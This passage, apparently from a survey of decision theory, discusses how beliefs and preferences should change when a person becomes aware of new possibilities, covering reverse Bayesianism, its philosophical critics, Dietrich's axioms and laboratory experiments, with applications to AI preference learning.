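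The obvious repair is to keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob and let the credence in "tenant" rise. Mahtani's second case blocks it. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time you should keep the ratio between heads and tails and lower your credence in the lion. With illustrative numbers, the sensible responses are:

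| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.33 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.33 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.33 | Stonehenge | – | 0.1 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.67 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two cases have the same "before" column and the same logical relations between the rows, so no rule based only on the old credences and the logic can give the right answer in both. Mahtani tests a proposal from an earlier draft by Steele and Stefánsson, which applies the ratio rule only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. They count it as irrelevant if it excludes both of the old possibilities. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the credences in those two have to stay equal. If you gave Stonehenge 0.2, heads and the lion would get 0.4 each, and you would expect a fair coin to land tails 60%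 of the time.

Mahtani concludes that the difference must lie in attitudes you already had towards the possibilities you were not thinking about. Suppose you learn that another tenant is in the shower. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal housing, but astonished if Bob and his landlord are close friends of yours and you have often stayed in their small flat. You had not consciously considered another tenant in either case, so your conscious credences cannot explain the difference. Mahtani thinks you had a dispositional attitude, which shows in how you would react or bet if the question came up. If that attitude counts as a credence, ordinary conditionalisation may be able to explain what happens when evidence brings the possibility to mind.

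Bradley accepts Mahtani's objection to the ratio rule, but not her explanation. He imagines someone who has never heard of a quetzal and who is disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". This person would bet at even odds that quetzals can fly. It doesn't follow that he has a credence of 0.5 that they can, or that he should adopt one when he learns what they are. Bradley also separates possibilities that a person has merely not attended to, such as whether there is milk in the fridge, from ones she could not have conceived of. For example, ancient Egyptians could not have conceived of smartphones, so they had no dispositions worth consulting about smartphone battery life. Mahtani similarly limits her claim to exclude radically new concepts.

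The quetzal example shows that having a disposition does not by itself justify a belief. It is less damaging to Mahtani's own cases, where the dispositions rest on good reasons. You know that a fair coin lands tails half the time whatever is engraved on it, and you know roughly how many people could live in the flat. A preference learner would need access to this knowledge, whether or not we call it an attitude to the new possibility.

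Bradley prefers a solution from Roussos (2024), *Awareness revision and belief extension*, which divides awareness growth into two stages. You first revise your picture of the possibilities, which includes deciding which new proposition corresponds to each old one, and then you extend your credences. In the shower case, the old possibility "Bob, or in other words a tenant" corresponds to the new possibility "Bob". In the coin case, "lion, or in other words tails" corresponds to "tails", which now covers both the lion and Stonehenge. Once you have matched the propositions, the ratio rule gives a sensible answer in each case. Mahtani's contradiction arises only if you match one old possibility to two new ones at the same time.

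This rescues the rule from contradiction, but applying it now depends mostly on the matching. Roussos proposes, as a partial solution, that people should match conservatively, keeping their earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities wherever the discovery has not disturbed it. Bradley says the approach still needs a fuller account of why one match is better than another. The entry "fish over soup" from the meal-planning example raises the same problem, because the system has to match the old word "soup" to something new.

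The matching problem disappears on de Canson's view that all awareness growth is refinement. If someone receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, de Canson holds that any orthodox model of her must also include a third proposition, "something else", because novels and poems don't exhaust the possibilities. When she learns about short stories, she splits "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again". "Novel" and "poems" carry over unchanged, so it is clear what they correspond to.

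De Canson answers the usual doubts about catch-alls such as "something else" by pointing out that it is sometimes easier to assign a probability to them than to the familiar options. If a friend who loves experimental writing gives someone a book, the recipient has good reason to think it is neither a novel nor poems, even with no idea which of those two is more likely.

The view that all awareness growth is refinement separates Mahtani's two cases, because the unnamed remainder is a separate possibility alongside Bob and the landlord in the shower case but part of tails in the coin case. The view helps less when someone has already divided all her credence between the landlord and Bob, because the remainder and every part of it then have zero credence. De Canson treats the conviction that one's list is complete as an instance of a more general problem, that orthodox Bayesianism expects people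 to recognise every logical and modal relation between propositions. Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example is already a refinement, so calling all growth refinement does not explain why the credence ratios in that example should stay fixed.

### Whether the old credences keep their authority

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, questions the premise that beliefs should stay the same unless something gives you a reason to revise them. In one example, you are wondering about the politics of your friend Jan. With no relevant information, you assign probability 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two sorts of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably switch to 1/4 for each of the four positions, because you would have done that at the start had you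 known about all four. You would then consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although you previously considered the two equally likely.

One might object that splitting a category shouldn't make it more probable, since nobody would give 1/3 each to heads, the lion and Stonehenge. Pettigrew answers that it isn't clear which political positions are main categories and which are subcategories, because people compete to have their own position count as a main one. His example depends, though, on how you arrived at the original probabilities of 1/3. If you had based them on a survey of people like Jan, learning a new word for some of the liberals would give you no reason to change those probabilities.

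Pettigrew then asks whether the standard arguments for conditionalisation can be extended to settle the matter. He examines six arguments in three pairs. In each pair, one appeals to practical benefits and the other to epistemic benefits such as accuracy, which is how close a person's credences are to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

In one pair of arguments, a person compares plans for updating and picks the one with the highest expected value by her current credences. For new evidence, the best plan is to conditionalise. She can calculate the expected value of such a plan because each possibility she has in mind specifies what evidence she would receive. But none of them specifies what she will become aware of, so she cannot do the same for awareness growth, and these arguments allow any response to it. Pettigrew considers filling in the missing credences for her in a way that fits her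 old ones, which would imply that she should keep all her old credences. He thinks this assumes what is in dispute, namely that she should still judge things from her old point of view.

Another pair of arguments shows that a person's current credences must be a weighted average of those she might move to. Otherwise, however things turn out, she does worse than she could have done. In the practical version, she accepts bets that together are certain to lose money. This requirement carries over to awareness growth, but it is very weak. Suppose you think Jan is as likely to be on the left as on the right. You plan to raise your credence in the right to 7/12 if you learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and to lower it to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. The plan is bizarre, but it meets the requirement because 1/2 is the average of 7/12 and 5/12.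 Nearly any actual change meets it too, because we can imagine another discovery that would have moved you the opposite way.

The remaining two arguments don't involve plans. They say that the new credences should be those with the highest expected value, calculated from the old credences. After a refinement, the old credences give themselves the highest expected value, so the credence in "liberal" should stay at 1/3. After an expansion, the expected value can't be calculated this way, because the old possibilities no longer cover everything that could be true. The result for refinements is the only strong support that the six arguments give to anything like the ratio rule, and it conflicts with Pettigrew's judgement about Jan.

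Pettigrew resolves the conflict by arguing that these calculations bind you only while your old credences still have authority for you. He assumes that the same evidence can permit several different sets of credences. Yours then have no special standing except that you see the world through them, and a discovery can make you step back and stop seeing it that way. This typically happens when you realise that you would now have different credences if you had known about the new possibility from the start. He thinks it happens more often with awareness growth than with new evidence, because people have usually already considered that they might receive a given piece of evidence. He doesn't think there is a rule about when someone should step back.

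Becoming aware of a new possibility can also reveal a flaw in the old credences. Suppose you give credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then realise that Jan could be a leftist. Your old credences would have led you to pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that pay £3 if you win. You would break even if Jan held any of the three positions and lose £3 if Jan were a leftist, with no chance of a gain. This is a reason to lower your total credence in the old possibilities, but it doesn't favour lowering them all by the same proportion.

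Karni and Vierø's derivation of the ratio rule can't settle the dispute either, because it assumes awareness consistency, which someone who has abandoned her old credences would reject along with the rule.

### A small doubt about the old credences

Schipper shows that even slight doubt can have the same effect. Suppose that before hearing the forecast, the conservationist is 90% confident in her estimate that the probability of a drought is 1/2, and gives the other 10% to a rival estimate of 2/3. In Schipper's model, she acts on the estimate she thinks is more likely to be right rather than averaging the two, so her working credence in a drought is 1/2.

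She then becomes aware of a further question, such as whether there will be a late frost. Each estimate now has to cover four possibilities instead of two, and the ratio rule doesn't specify how to divide the old credences among them. Suppose she can think of ten ways to extend her main estimate and spreads her 90% confidence in it evenly over them, so each gets 9%. She can think of only one way to extend the rival, which keeps its 10%. The rival's extension is now the most likely estimate, so she adopts it, and her working credence in a drought rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Every extension obeys the ratio rule, and so does the way she divides her confidence among them, but an observer would see her working credences break it.

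This can happen even if she starts out more confident. If she began with 99% confidence and split it evenly among a hundred extensions, each would get 0.99%, and the rival, at 1%, would still be the most probable. The result depends on her acting on a single estimate. If she averaged the estimates instead, her credence in a drought would be about 0.52 both before and after, because none of the extensions changes how likely a drought is on the estimate it came from. Schipper takes the model from work on how people abandon one hypothesis for another after surprising news, and it may describe someone who relies on one working theory better than someone who weighs several.

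Schipper offers the example as either a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or a generalisation of it. He suggests that the ordinary rule suits everyday discoveries and his version may suit transformative ones, which make a person reconsider the basis of her old beliefs. He still expects reverse Bayesianism to become more useful in economics, where it lets a modeller compare people's beliefs at different levels of awareness.

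### Where the rule still looks safe

Even critics of reverse Bayesianism accept it in some cases. Steele and Stefánsson think it is intuitively right when the discovery is irrelevant to the relative likelihood of the possibilities you already knew about. If you thought tonight's film was twice as likely to be in German as in French, and you then realise that it could be a drama, you should normally still think German twice as likely. Pettigrew thinks most discoveries affect only a small part of what a person believes. Learning that Jan might be a leftist can change your credences about her politics, but it gives you no reason to rethink how many white rhinos are left in the wild.

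In the master's thesis *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) accepts that the rule has exceptions but argues that it can still be part of a general procedure for revising credences. A preference learner could use the rule in roughly that way by provisionally keeping the old ratios and asking the principal a few questions before relying on them. It would need to know what her old words now refer to, whether the new possibility makes one old possibility more likely relative to another, and whether she would have judged the old possibilities differently had she known about the new one from the start.

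In the horse race, the names "Speedy" and "Steady" still refer to the same horses, and you know nothing about the newcomer that would favour either of them. You would also have studied their form in the same way if you had known that three horses could run. Bradley makes an exception for cases where the horses perform differently depending on how many are running, because you have then learned something about Speedy and Steady as well, and the ratio of their probabilities can change.

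## Whether old preferences survive a discovery

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for beliefs, but Karni and Vierø's derivation of it also assumes that a discovery leaves a person's existing tastes unchanged. This axiom, called invariant risk preferences, rules out the case where someone hears of a new dish, keeps all her old beliefs, and stops liking what she used to eat. The axiom matters more to a preference learner than the rule for beliefs does, because a reward model mostly records a person's tastes and contains little or nothing about her beliefs.

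### What invariant risk preferences requires

Under the axiom of Karni and Vierø, a person ranks lotteries over old outcomes the same way before and after a discovery. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, so she keeps her ranking of the old outcomes. She also keeps the relative strength of her preferences among them, which shows in the gambles she accepts.

Suppose the woman from the turmeric example values bread at 0, plain soup at 1 and fish at 2. She is then indifferent between plain soup for certain and a coin toss between fish and bread. If she comes to prefer the coin toss after hearing of omelettes, she violates the axiom, even though she still ranks fish above plain soup and plain soup above bread.

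The ratio rule depends on this assumption because choices between bets depend on both beliefs and tastes. In the conservationist example, the ratio stayed at 3 to 2 because she was still indifferent between the two bets and their prizes were still worth 2 and 3 units. If the discovery had raised the value of the second prize to 4 units, the same indifference would imply a ratio of 2 to 1. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell these cases apart. Karni and Vierø's proof therefore first uses the axiom to put her old and new utilities on one scale, then compares her probabilities.

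The assumption that old preferences survive a discovery remains even without a separate axiom, as Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed. Francetich and Schipper note that it is also implicit in research on games with unawareness.

In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) use certainty equivalents, which make the axiom testable. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the amount of money she likes exactly as much as the lottery. If the axiom holds, her certainty equivalent for an old lottery should not change when she discovers outcomes she had not foreseen. A change for one lottery would count strongly against the axiom, but finding no change would not show that the axiom holds for other lotteries.

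### Lancaster's complaint

Lancaster's complaint about consumer theory explains why a theorist would want an assumption like this. In a passage Karni and Vierø quote, he describes the theory as "replacing the old utility function by a completely new one" whenever a new good appears.

Relearning preferences from scratch takes many more questions than adding to them, even in a small case. Suppose a learner knows how a person ranks ten dishes, and the person then discovers an eleventh. If the old ranking survives, the learner can place the new dish with at most four questions, each comparing it with a dish in the middle of the remaining range. If the learner has to start again, it could need at least 26 questions to rank all eleven. This is a good reason to hope that old preferences survive, but it isn't evidence that they do.

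Lancaster's own remedy was to treat goods as bundles of characteristics and assume that people care about those characteristics. This approach, like a reward model that scores dishes by their features, can value a new dish with familiar characteristics but not one with a flavour the woman has never judged.

*Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) allows for new characteristics by letting a person's preferences depend on which characteristics she is aware of. For example, someone might rank possible partners by looks and income, then rank them differently once she becomes aware of how they behave in a quarrel. This seems realistic, but Lancaster's complaint applies again unless the theory limits how much the two rankings can differ.

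### Dietrich's rules for what a discovery leaves alone

*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) sets such a limit. Dietrich's theory covers people who discover new outcomes or finer distinctions between outcomes. Karni and Vierø's theory covers only the discovery of new outcomes, because it does not divide the old ones any further.

Dietrich proves that a person satisfies six axioms, adapted from the standard ones for expected utility, if and only if she maximises expected utility at every level of awareness and follows three rules when her awareness changes:

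- Her utilities for unaffected outcomes change only by an increasing affine transformation.
- Her probabilities for unaffected events change only in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have probabilities that never depend on how she describes the world.

An outcome is unaffected if she has it in mind both before and after the discovery, with the same boundaries. If she starts to distinguish two kinds of soup, "soup" is affected and "bread" is not. An increasing affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same number to each:

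$$u_1(x) = a\,u_0(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of this kind. If the woman's utilities for bread, plain soup and fish go from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 15 and 20, then *a* is 5 and *b* is 10. Her tastes have not changed, because soup is still halfway between bread and fish and she would accept the same gambles as before.

Dietrich also describes someone who can break the rule because she scores each outcome by its place in her ranking. For example, she gives bread 1, soup 2 and fish 3. Then she discovers omelettes and ranks them between soup and fish, so fish moves up to 4. A coin toss between fish and bread used to be worth 2, the same as soup, but it is now worth 2.5, so she prefers it to soup. She has kept the order of her old dishes but changed their relative values. With only two unaffected outcomes, the rule would have required only that she keep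 their order.

These results describe a consistent person, which real people may not be. The rule for utilities assumes that someone ranks two acts the same way in every situation where she can conceive of both. Dietrich accepts that it is debatable whether this consistency is part of the standard theory or goes beyond it.

### Two readings of the soup entry

The entry "fish over soup" can be read as being about a coarse outcome, "soup", that the discovery has split into plain soup and turmeric soup. On this reading, plain soup is not an unaffected outcome, because the woman had never thought of it separately. So neither Dietrich's rule for utilities nor invariant risk preferences guarantees that she still ranks plain soup below fish. The learner needs a further assumption about how the value of a coarse outcome relates to the values of its parts.

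Dietrich offers a benchmark, on which the value of the coarse outcome is a weighted average:

$$u(\text{soup}) = w\,u(\text{turmeric soup}) + (1-w)\,u(\text{plain soup})$$

Suppose turmeric soup is worth 3, plain soup is worth 1, and the weight *w* on turmeric soup is 0.1. The old entry "soup" was then worth 1.2, against 2 for fish. Even without knowing *w*, the learner can conclude that if soup as a whole was worth less than fish and turmeric soup is worth more, plain soup must be worth less than fish.

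If she had never heard of turmeric, it is unclear where the weight would come from, and Dietrich doubts that someone with limited awareness could evaluate outcomes this way. She might instead have valued "soup" by a typical example. If all the soups she had in mind were plain, plain soup keeps the old value. But she could have undervalued the whole category, perhaps because the word "soup" made her think of hospital food. She could then have valued the coarse outcome less than either of its parts, and her preference for fish over soup would not determine how she ranks fish against plain soup.

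On the other reading, her ranking of the old outcomes has changed. This does not happen in Cadilhac and colleagues' story, where she still prefers fish when there is no turmeric in the house. But suppose the turmeric soup makes her like soup in general more, so that plain soup rises from 1 to 2.5 while fish stays at 2 and bread at 0. She now prefers plain soup to fish, although she was fully aware of both before the discovery. This violates invariant risk preferences, and describing the ingredients in more detail will not make the old comparison correct again.

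The two readings have different consequences for the learner's records. The table assumes that, if "soup" was split, fish still ranks above plain soup.

| Record from before the discovery | If "soup" was split | If her taste for soup changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose fish over a soup without turmeric | Still valid for plain soup | Out of date |
| Chose fish over "soup of the day", which contained turmeric without her knowing | Not evidence that she dislikes turmeric soup | Out of date, and not evidence about turmeric soup |
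| Chose plain soup over bread | Still valid | Still valid, but the gap is now larger |
| Chose fish over bread | Still valid | Still valid if the change affected only soup |
| General entry "fish over soup" | True of plain soup, false of turmeric soup | False of both |

The second row reflects a distinction in Dietrich's theory between a concrete option and a person's description of it. Suppose a restaurant offers the same soup and the same alternative in January and June. A diner passes over the soup in January, when she thinks of it as "soup", but orders it in June, when she thinks of it as "turmeric soup". Her choice has reversed, yet she may not have changed her ranking of any two options as she described them. If so, a learner that identifies dishes only by their ingredients will wrongly infer that her tastes changed.

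### Evidence that could separate the readings

The most direct evidence is a new choice between the old outcomes, fish and plain soup, when no turmeric is available. If the woman chooses fish, this favours the split, while plain soup favours a change of taste. Her choice between fish and turmeric soup would not help, because she prefers turmeric soup on both readings.

One dinner is weak evidence if her choices are noisy. Under the choice rule for reward models with β = 1, she picks fish over plain soup 73% of the time if plain soup is still worth 1, and 38% of the time if it is now worth 2.5. One choice of fish therefore roughly doubles the odds of the split over the change of taste. If the learner starts with even odds, five choices of fish in a row raise the odds to about 27 to 1.

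Comparing dishes can also miss a change in the strength of her preferences. Suppose turmeric soup makes plain soup seem dull, so that plain soup falls from 1 to 0.5. She still ranks it between bread and fish, so all the old comparisons are still correct. But she used to be indifferent between plain soup and a coin toss between fish and bread, and now she prefers the coin toss. A learner has to account for this change if it chooses between risky plans for dinner, but not if it only ranks dishes.

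The order of events can also help. In the original story, the woman loved the soup before she asked what was in it, so learning the name of the spice can't be what made her like it. This fits the idea that she discovered a distinction she already cared about, but it isn't conclusive, because eating the soup could have changed her taste.

Dietrich suggests that an observer could work out someone's old categories from several sources, including how the options were presented to her, what she reports about her own concepts, and her choices. If the old menu listed only "soup", it is more plausible that she treated soup as a single option than if the menu listed tomato, leek and onion soup separately. Asking her now what she meant then is less reliable, because she has to reconstruct a distinction she hadn't made.

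A more basic objection is that any change of taste could be redescribed as a split. "Plain soup before knowing about turmeric" and "plain soup after knowing about turmeric" could be called different outcomes, so that she never changed her mind about either. If such descriptions are allowed, nothing she does could violate the axiom of invariant risk preferences. A learner should therefore fix in advance which differences can separate two outcomes. Ingredients and health effects are reasonable candidates, since she could give them as reasons for her choice. Her knowing about turmeric should not count by itself.

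### Experiences that change what a person values

Dietrich, like Bradley, distinguishes what a person overlooks from what she cannot yet imagine, such as a flavour unlike any she has tasted. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of life's most important choices involve outcomes that people cannot imagine beforehand. Someone who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for her, and the experience may also change what she cares about.

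On Paul's account, this rules out the usual way of planning rationally. To compare expected utilities, the person has to assign a value to each outcome, but she can't do so if the value depends on what the outcome will be like for her and she can only learn this by living through it. She could ask parents or read surveys of their happiness, but Paul replies that such evidence describes other people's lives, not what her own would be like. If the choice will change her preferences, it is also unclear which ones she should use. Paul suggests that she could decide instead by considering whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

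Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, treat these choices as cases of anticipated awareness growth. The person expects one of her options to make her aware of possibilities she can't now describe. She is therefore uncertain about what the possible outcomes are as well as which will happen. They argue that decision theory can be extended to cover such choices, though there are limits to how well she can plan for them. For instance, she might put a rough value on "being a parent in ways I can't yet picture", but she can't work out in advance what to do in each case.

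This explains Paul's first problem better than the second. Becoming aware of new outcomes does not by itself change how someone ranks the old ones. Suppose a woman preferred a promotion to free evenings, but reversed that preference after having a child. If "free evenings" now means evenings with her child, the discovery may have split an old outcome. If she would also choose a free evening alone over the promotion, and the promotion would involve the same work as before, she seems to value the old outcomes differently. A system that had learned her preferences before the birth would need to distinguish these cases, and her expectation of being transformed would not be enough to do so.

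### A test for the learner

When a discovery seems to conflict with an old preference, the learner can try to recreate the old comparison without the discovery and see whether the old ranking returns. For the entry "fish over soup", it could ask three questions in order:

1. **Did the discovery split an old outcome?** The learner asks the woman to compare fish with plain soup and then with turmeric soup. If fish still beats plain soup, it can relabel the old records as comparisons with plain soup and start a new record for turmeric soup.
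2. **Did it supply a fact about an old outcome?** Suppose she has stopped choosing fish because she has read that her usual fish contains a lot of mercury. The learner asks what she would choose if the fish were free of mercury. If she would go back to fish, it can keep its estimates of how much she values taste and health, and change only the probability that the fish will harm her.
3. **Did it change how she values an old outcome?** If she now prefers plain soup to mercury-free fish, neither a new distinction nor a new fact explains the conflict. The learner should treat the old comparison as evidence about her earlier tastes, and check a few related ones, such as fish against bread, to see how far the change has spread.

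The second question is often hard to answer from behaviour alone. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, cite evidence that people who have lived through an economic crisis such as the Great Depression take fewer financial risks afterwards. They may have come to dislike risk more, or they may think another crash is more likely than they did before. To tell which, one would have to offer them gambles with known probabilities.

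The conclusion that her values have changed is also reliable only if the first two questions were answered correctly. Suppose the woman now orders plain soup because she has learned that overfishing is harming the sea. If the learner asks only about mercury, it will wrongly conclude that she has lost her taste for fish.

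## Laboratory tests of how people react to the unforeseen

A few economists have tested in the laboratory whether people keep their old beliefs and tastes after a discovery. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when a surprise added something to a world that otherwise stayed the same. When the old world might have been replaced altogether, people eventually abandoned their beliefs about it and formed completely different ones.

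### Producing a surprise without lying

An event is no longer unforeseen if experimenters warn people about it, but if they hide it and then let it affect people's pay, they could be accused of deception. Becker and colleagues therefore ran two versions of their first experiment. In one, the surprise was unannounced but didn't affect pay straight away, and in the other, it affected pay but participants had been warned.

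In both versions, participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 balls marked 190. The numbers were prizes in tokens worth five cents each, and each ball went back into the urn after the draw. Participants didn't know how many of each ball there were. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell the chance of a draw.

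The experimenters then brought out a second urn, drew a ball from it to reveal a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, and tipped its 15 balls into the first urn. Participants estimated the probabilities of all three prizes and named a new price. The experimenters had said in the unannounced version that the original urn contained "two and only two prizes", and in the forewarned version that they might add new balls at any point.

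The experimenters paid participants for their estimates using Karni's method. Suppose a participant thinks the 80-token prize has a probability of 0.4. A computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below her reported estimate, she gets a chance at the prize equal to its true share of the urn. Otherwise, her chance equals the random number. If she reports 0.6 and the computer picks 0.5, she gets what she believes is a 0.4 chance, when an honest report would have given her 0.5. Understating her estimate can also leave her with what she believes is a worse chance, so she does best by reporting honestly.

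Becker and colleagues call the unannounced surprise only "reasonably unforeseeable". They count an event as unforeseen if a person had never thought of it or had given it probability zero. Anyone can imagine a third kind of ball in an urn, so participants may have thought of it and dismissed it because of what the experimenters told them. Reverse Bayesianism makes the same prediction in both cases, but the results may not carry over to someone who hears of a thing she had no concept of, like the woman who had never heard of turmeric.

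### How closely people kept the old ratios

The experiment had 344 participants, recruited in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The true ratio of 80-token balls to 190-token balls was 24 to 36, or 0.67, and adding other balls did not change it. The table shows how much participants' own ratios changed.

| Group | People | Size of average change in ratio | Largest average change within the 95% interval | People who kept their ratio exactly |
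|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, low prize | 75 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 23 |
| Unannounced, high prize | 75 | 0.039 | 0.14 | 12 |
| Forewarned, low prize | 93 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 23 |
| Forewarned, high prize | 100 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 10 |

The ratios stayed stable even though participants took the new balls into account. On average, participants lowered their estimates by 0.08 to 0.10 for the 80-token prize and by 0.11 to 0.14 for the 190-token prize. Someone who started from the true proportions and adjusted correctly for the new balls would have lowered them by 0.08 and 0.12, respectively.

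Only about a fifth of participants kept exactly the same ratio. Most of the others changed it slightly, and in three of the groups similar numbers raised and lowered it. But in the forewarned group with the high prize, 61 people moved it one way and 29 the other. This imbalance is statistically significant even after correcting for the number of tests, although the changes were mostly tiny. Its direction is unclear because the 61 changes are listed as increases in the 2022 paper but as decreases in the researchers' 2023 slides.

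Becker and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, because failing to find a systematic departure does not prove that there is none. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were between 7 and 16 times more probable if the average change was zero than under an alternative that allowed for a range of changes. This is positive evidence for the rule, but only as a description of the average. Becker and colleagues go too far when they take the 95% intervals to show that 95% of participants deviated very little. The intervals estimate the average change, which could be zero even if half the group raised their ratios a lot and the other half lowered them. A system that serves one principal needs an estimate of how much individuals vary.

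The experiment only partly rules out another rule, in which people make room for the new prize by subtracting the same amount from both old estimates instead of shrinking them in proportion. Under that rule, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 would become 0.3 and 0.5, and their ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.60. The intervals for three of the groups are just narrow enough to exclude an average change of that size, but the interval for the fourth is not. An urn with more lopsided contents would have made the two rules easier to tell apart.

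Participants who did well on a short test of abstract reasoning followed the rule no more closely than the others, which suggests that confusion does not explain the departures from it. The task also favoured the rule, because nobody had touched the old balls and so keeping their ratio was correct. Steele and Stefánsson would accept the rule here, but they object to it for discoveries like the surprise party, which change how well the old possibilities fit the evidence. How people behave with urns can't settle what someone ought to believe in such cases.

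### Room for colours not yet seen

In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School each drew 30 marbles, one at a time, from each of four virtual urns. Nobody told them which colours to expect. After every draw, they estimated the share of each colour they had seen and the share of "any other possible color".

The researchers could analyse 427 occasions on which a third colour turned up. On 193 of these, the participant kept exactly the same ratio between her estimates for the first two colours. But on 116 of the 193 she left both estimates unchanged, perhaps because the software had a button for filling in the previous answers. No departure from constant ratios was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The support for constant ratios is weaker than in the first experiment, though, because three of the eleven Bayes factors were below 3, the researchers'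 threshold for strong evidence.

These participants weren't fully unaware of the new colours either, since the answer form reminded them after each draw that there might be others. As in Schipper's urn example, they could give a new colour part of the probability they had assigned to "any other color", without changing their estimates for the old colours. An orthodox Bayesian with a catch-all possibility would do this too, so the result doesn't favour reverse Bayesianism over orthodox Bayesianism.

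However, participants gave the new colour and the remaining catch-all together significantly more probability than they had given the old catch-all. Becker and colleagues attribute this to unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a category more likely once someone names its parts. Some increase would be reasonable, because drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains green marbles. The pattern resembles Pettigrew's example of Jan's politics, except that Pettigrew thinks such an increase can be rational even without new evidence.

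How much probability people reserve for the unknown also seems to depend on how the experimenter asks. In the first experiment, participants could leave some probability for prizes they had not seen, because their estimates did not have to add up to one, but 182 of the 193 who had been forewarned left none. In the second, about a third of participants still expected an unseen colour after the last draw.

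Yet these forewarned participants wanted about 137 tokens to sell a draw from the original urn, compared with 110 in the unannounced version. Becker and colleagues suggest that participants felt more hope than fear about the unknown. If so, the prices reflected a possibility that the stated probabilities left out, and a preference learner that collected only probabilities would have missed it. The researchers caution that people tend to ask higher selling prices for more uncertain prospects anyway.

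### When the urn itself may have changed

In these two experiments, the result that reverse Bayesianism predicts is indistinguishable from a null result, as Becker (2023) acknowledged in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* when registering a follow-up. Participants might have kept their ratios because they followed the rule or because they were complacent and never reconsidered them.

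The follow-up therefore gave people a reason to change their ratios. Its 241 participants each drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns. The experimenters told all of them that the mix of colours might change partway through, but told only half that any new mix would have five equally common colours. The change became possible after the 30th draw for the first urn, the 20th for the second and the 10th for the third.

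A made-up example shows why the ratios should move. Someone estimates that an urn is 60% red and 30% blue, then draws a green marble. She now thinks it equally likely that the urn is the same as before or that it has switched to five equally common colours, including red and blue. If it is the same, suppose her estimates for red and blue stay at 60% and 30%. If it has switched, both are 20%. Averaging the two gives 40% red and 25% blue, so the ratio of red to blue falls from 2 to 1.6. As she becomes surer of the switch, the ratio falls towards 1.

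Becker and colleagues found that participants eventually overhauled their model of the old urn when such a change was possible. The result makes it less likely that people in the earlier experiments kept their ratios merely out of inertia. It also shows a limit of the rule, similar to Bradley's exception in the horse race, because an unexpected colour could signal that the old proportions no longer held.

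The experimenters had announced that a change was possible, so the overhaul was not a response to something completely unforeseen. Someone who gave the change some probability in advance could reach the same beliefs by ordinary conditionalisation. Discovering a new colour can leave the principal's old beliefs intact or undermine them, depending on whether she thinks that the process behind the old outcomes is still at work. A preference learner would therefore have to ask her about that process as well as about the new colour.

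None of these experiments tested refinement on its own, although some of the hardest counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism involve refinement. Bossaerts and Vizard (2026), in *Belief Repair After Neglected Events*, registered a study that does. Participants follow a series of clues about which of several conditions is present, and one condition then splits into two subtypes. In one split, the new description changes what the earlier clues mean, and in another it only relabels the condition. If people go back over the old clues, they should favour one subtype after the informative split, and their belief in the condition as a whole may fall. If they work only from their current beliefs, they should respond similarly to both splits. Bossaerts and Vizard aim for 80 usable participants and have not yet reported results.

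### Whether surprises change people's taste for risk

The urn prices from the first experiment allow a crude check of whether a surprise changes the value of the old outcomes. In the unannounced version, participants valued the original urn at about 110 tokens. After the experimenters added the new balls, a fifth of the total, the average price was 86 tokens with the low prize and 154 with the high one. If the old part of the urn had kept its value, simple averaging would give 91 and 163, slightly more than the observed prices. This calculation ignores dislike of risk, which participants evidently had, since they would have sold a draw worth 146 tokens on average for 110.

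Two other experiments looked at risk directly. In the one by Mengel and colleagues, participants made choices over 32 periods. During the first half, some of them had a very imperfect idea of what could happen. In the second half, these participants chose safer lotteries more often than the others did, and lotteries with widely varying prizes less often. Pleasant surprises had the same effect as unpleasant ones, so bad luck alone does not explain the difference.

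If the surprises changed how much people disliked risk, that would be evidence against the axiom of invariant risk preferences. But the surprises may instead have changed people's beliefs, as living through an economic crisis may do. Participants who had just seen outcomes that nobody had mentioned might have suspected that the later lotteries also had undisclosed outcomes.

Ma and Schipper could compare each person with herself. Their participants chose repeatedly between a lottery and various sure amounts, which reveals roughly how much the lottery is worth to them. The first and third of the three phases were identical for everyone, and only the lottery in the second phase differed:

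- a standard lottery, as the control
- a lottery with some undisclosed outcomes, where participants knew how many outcomes there were
- a lottery with some undisclosed outcomes, where they did not know how many there were
- a lottery with outcomes that they had no hint of
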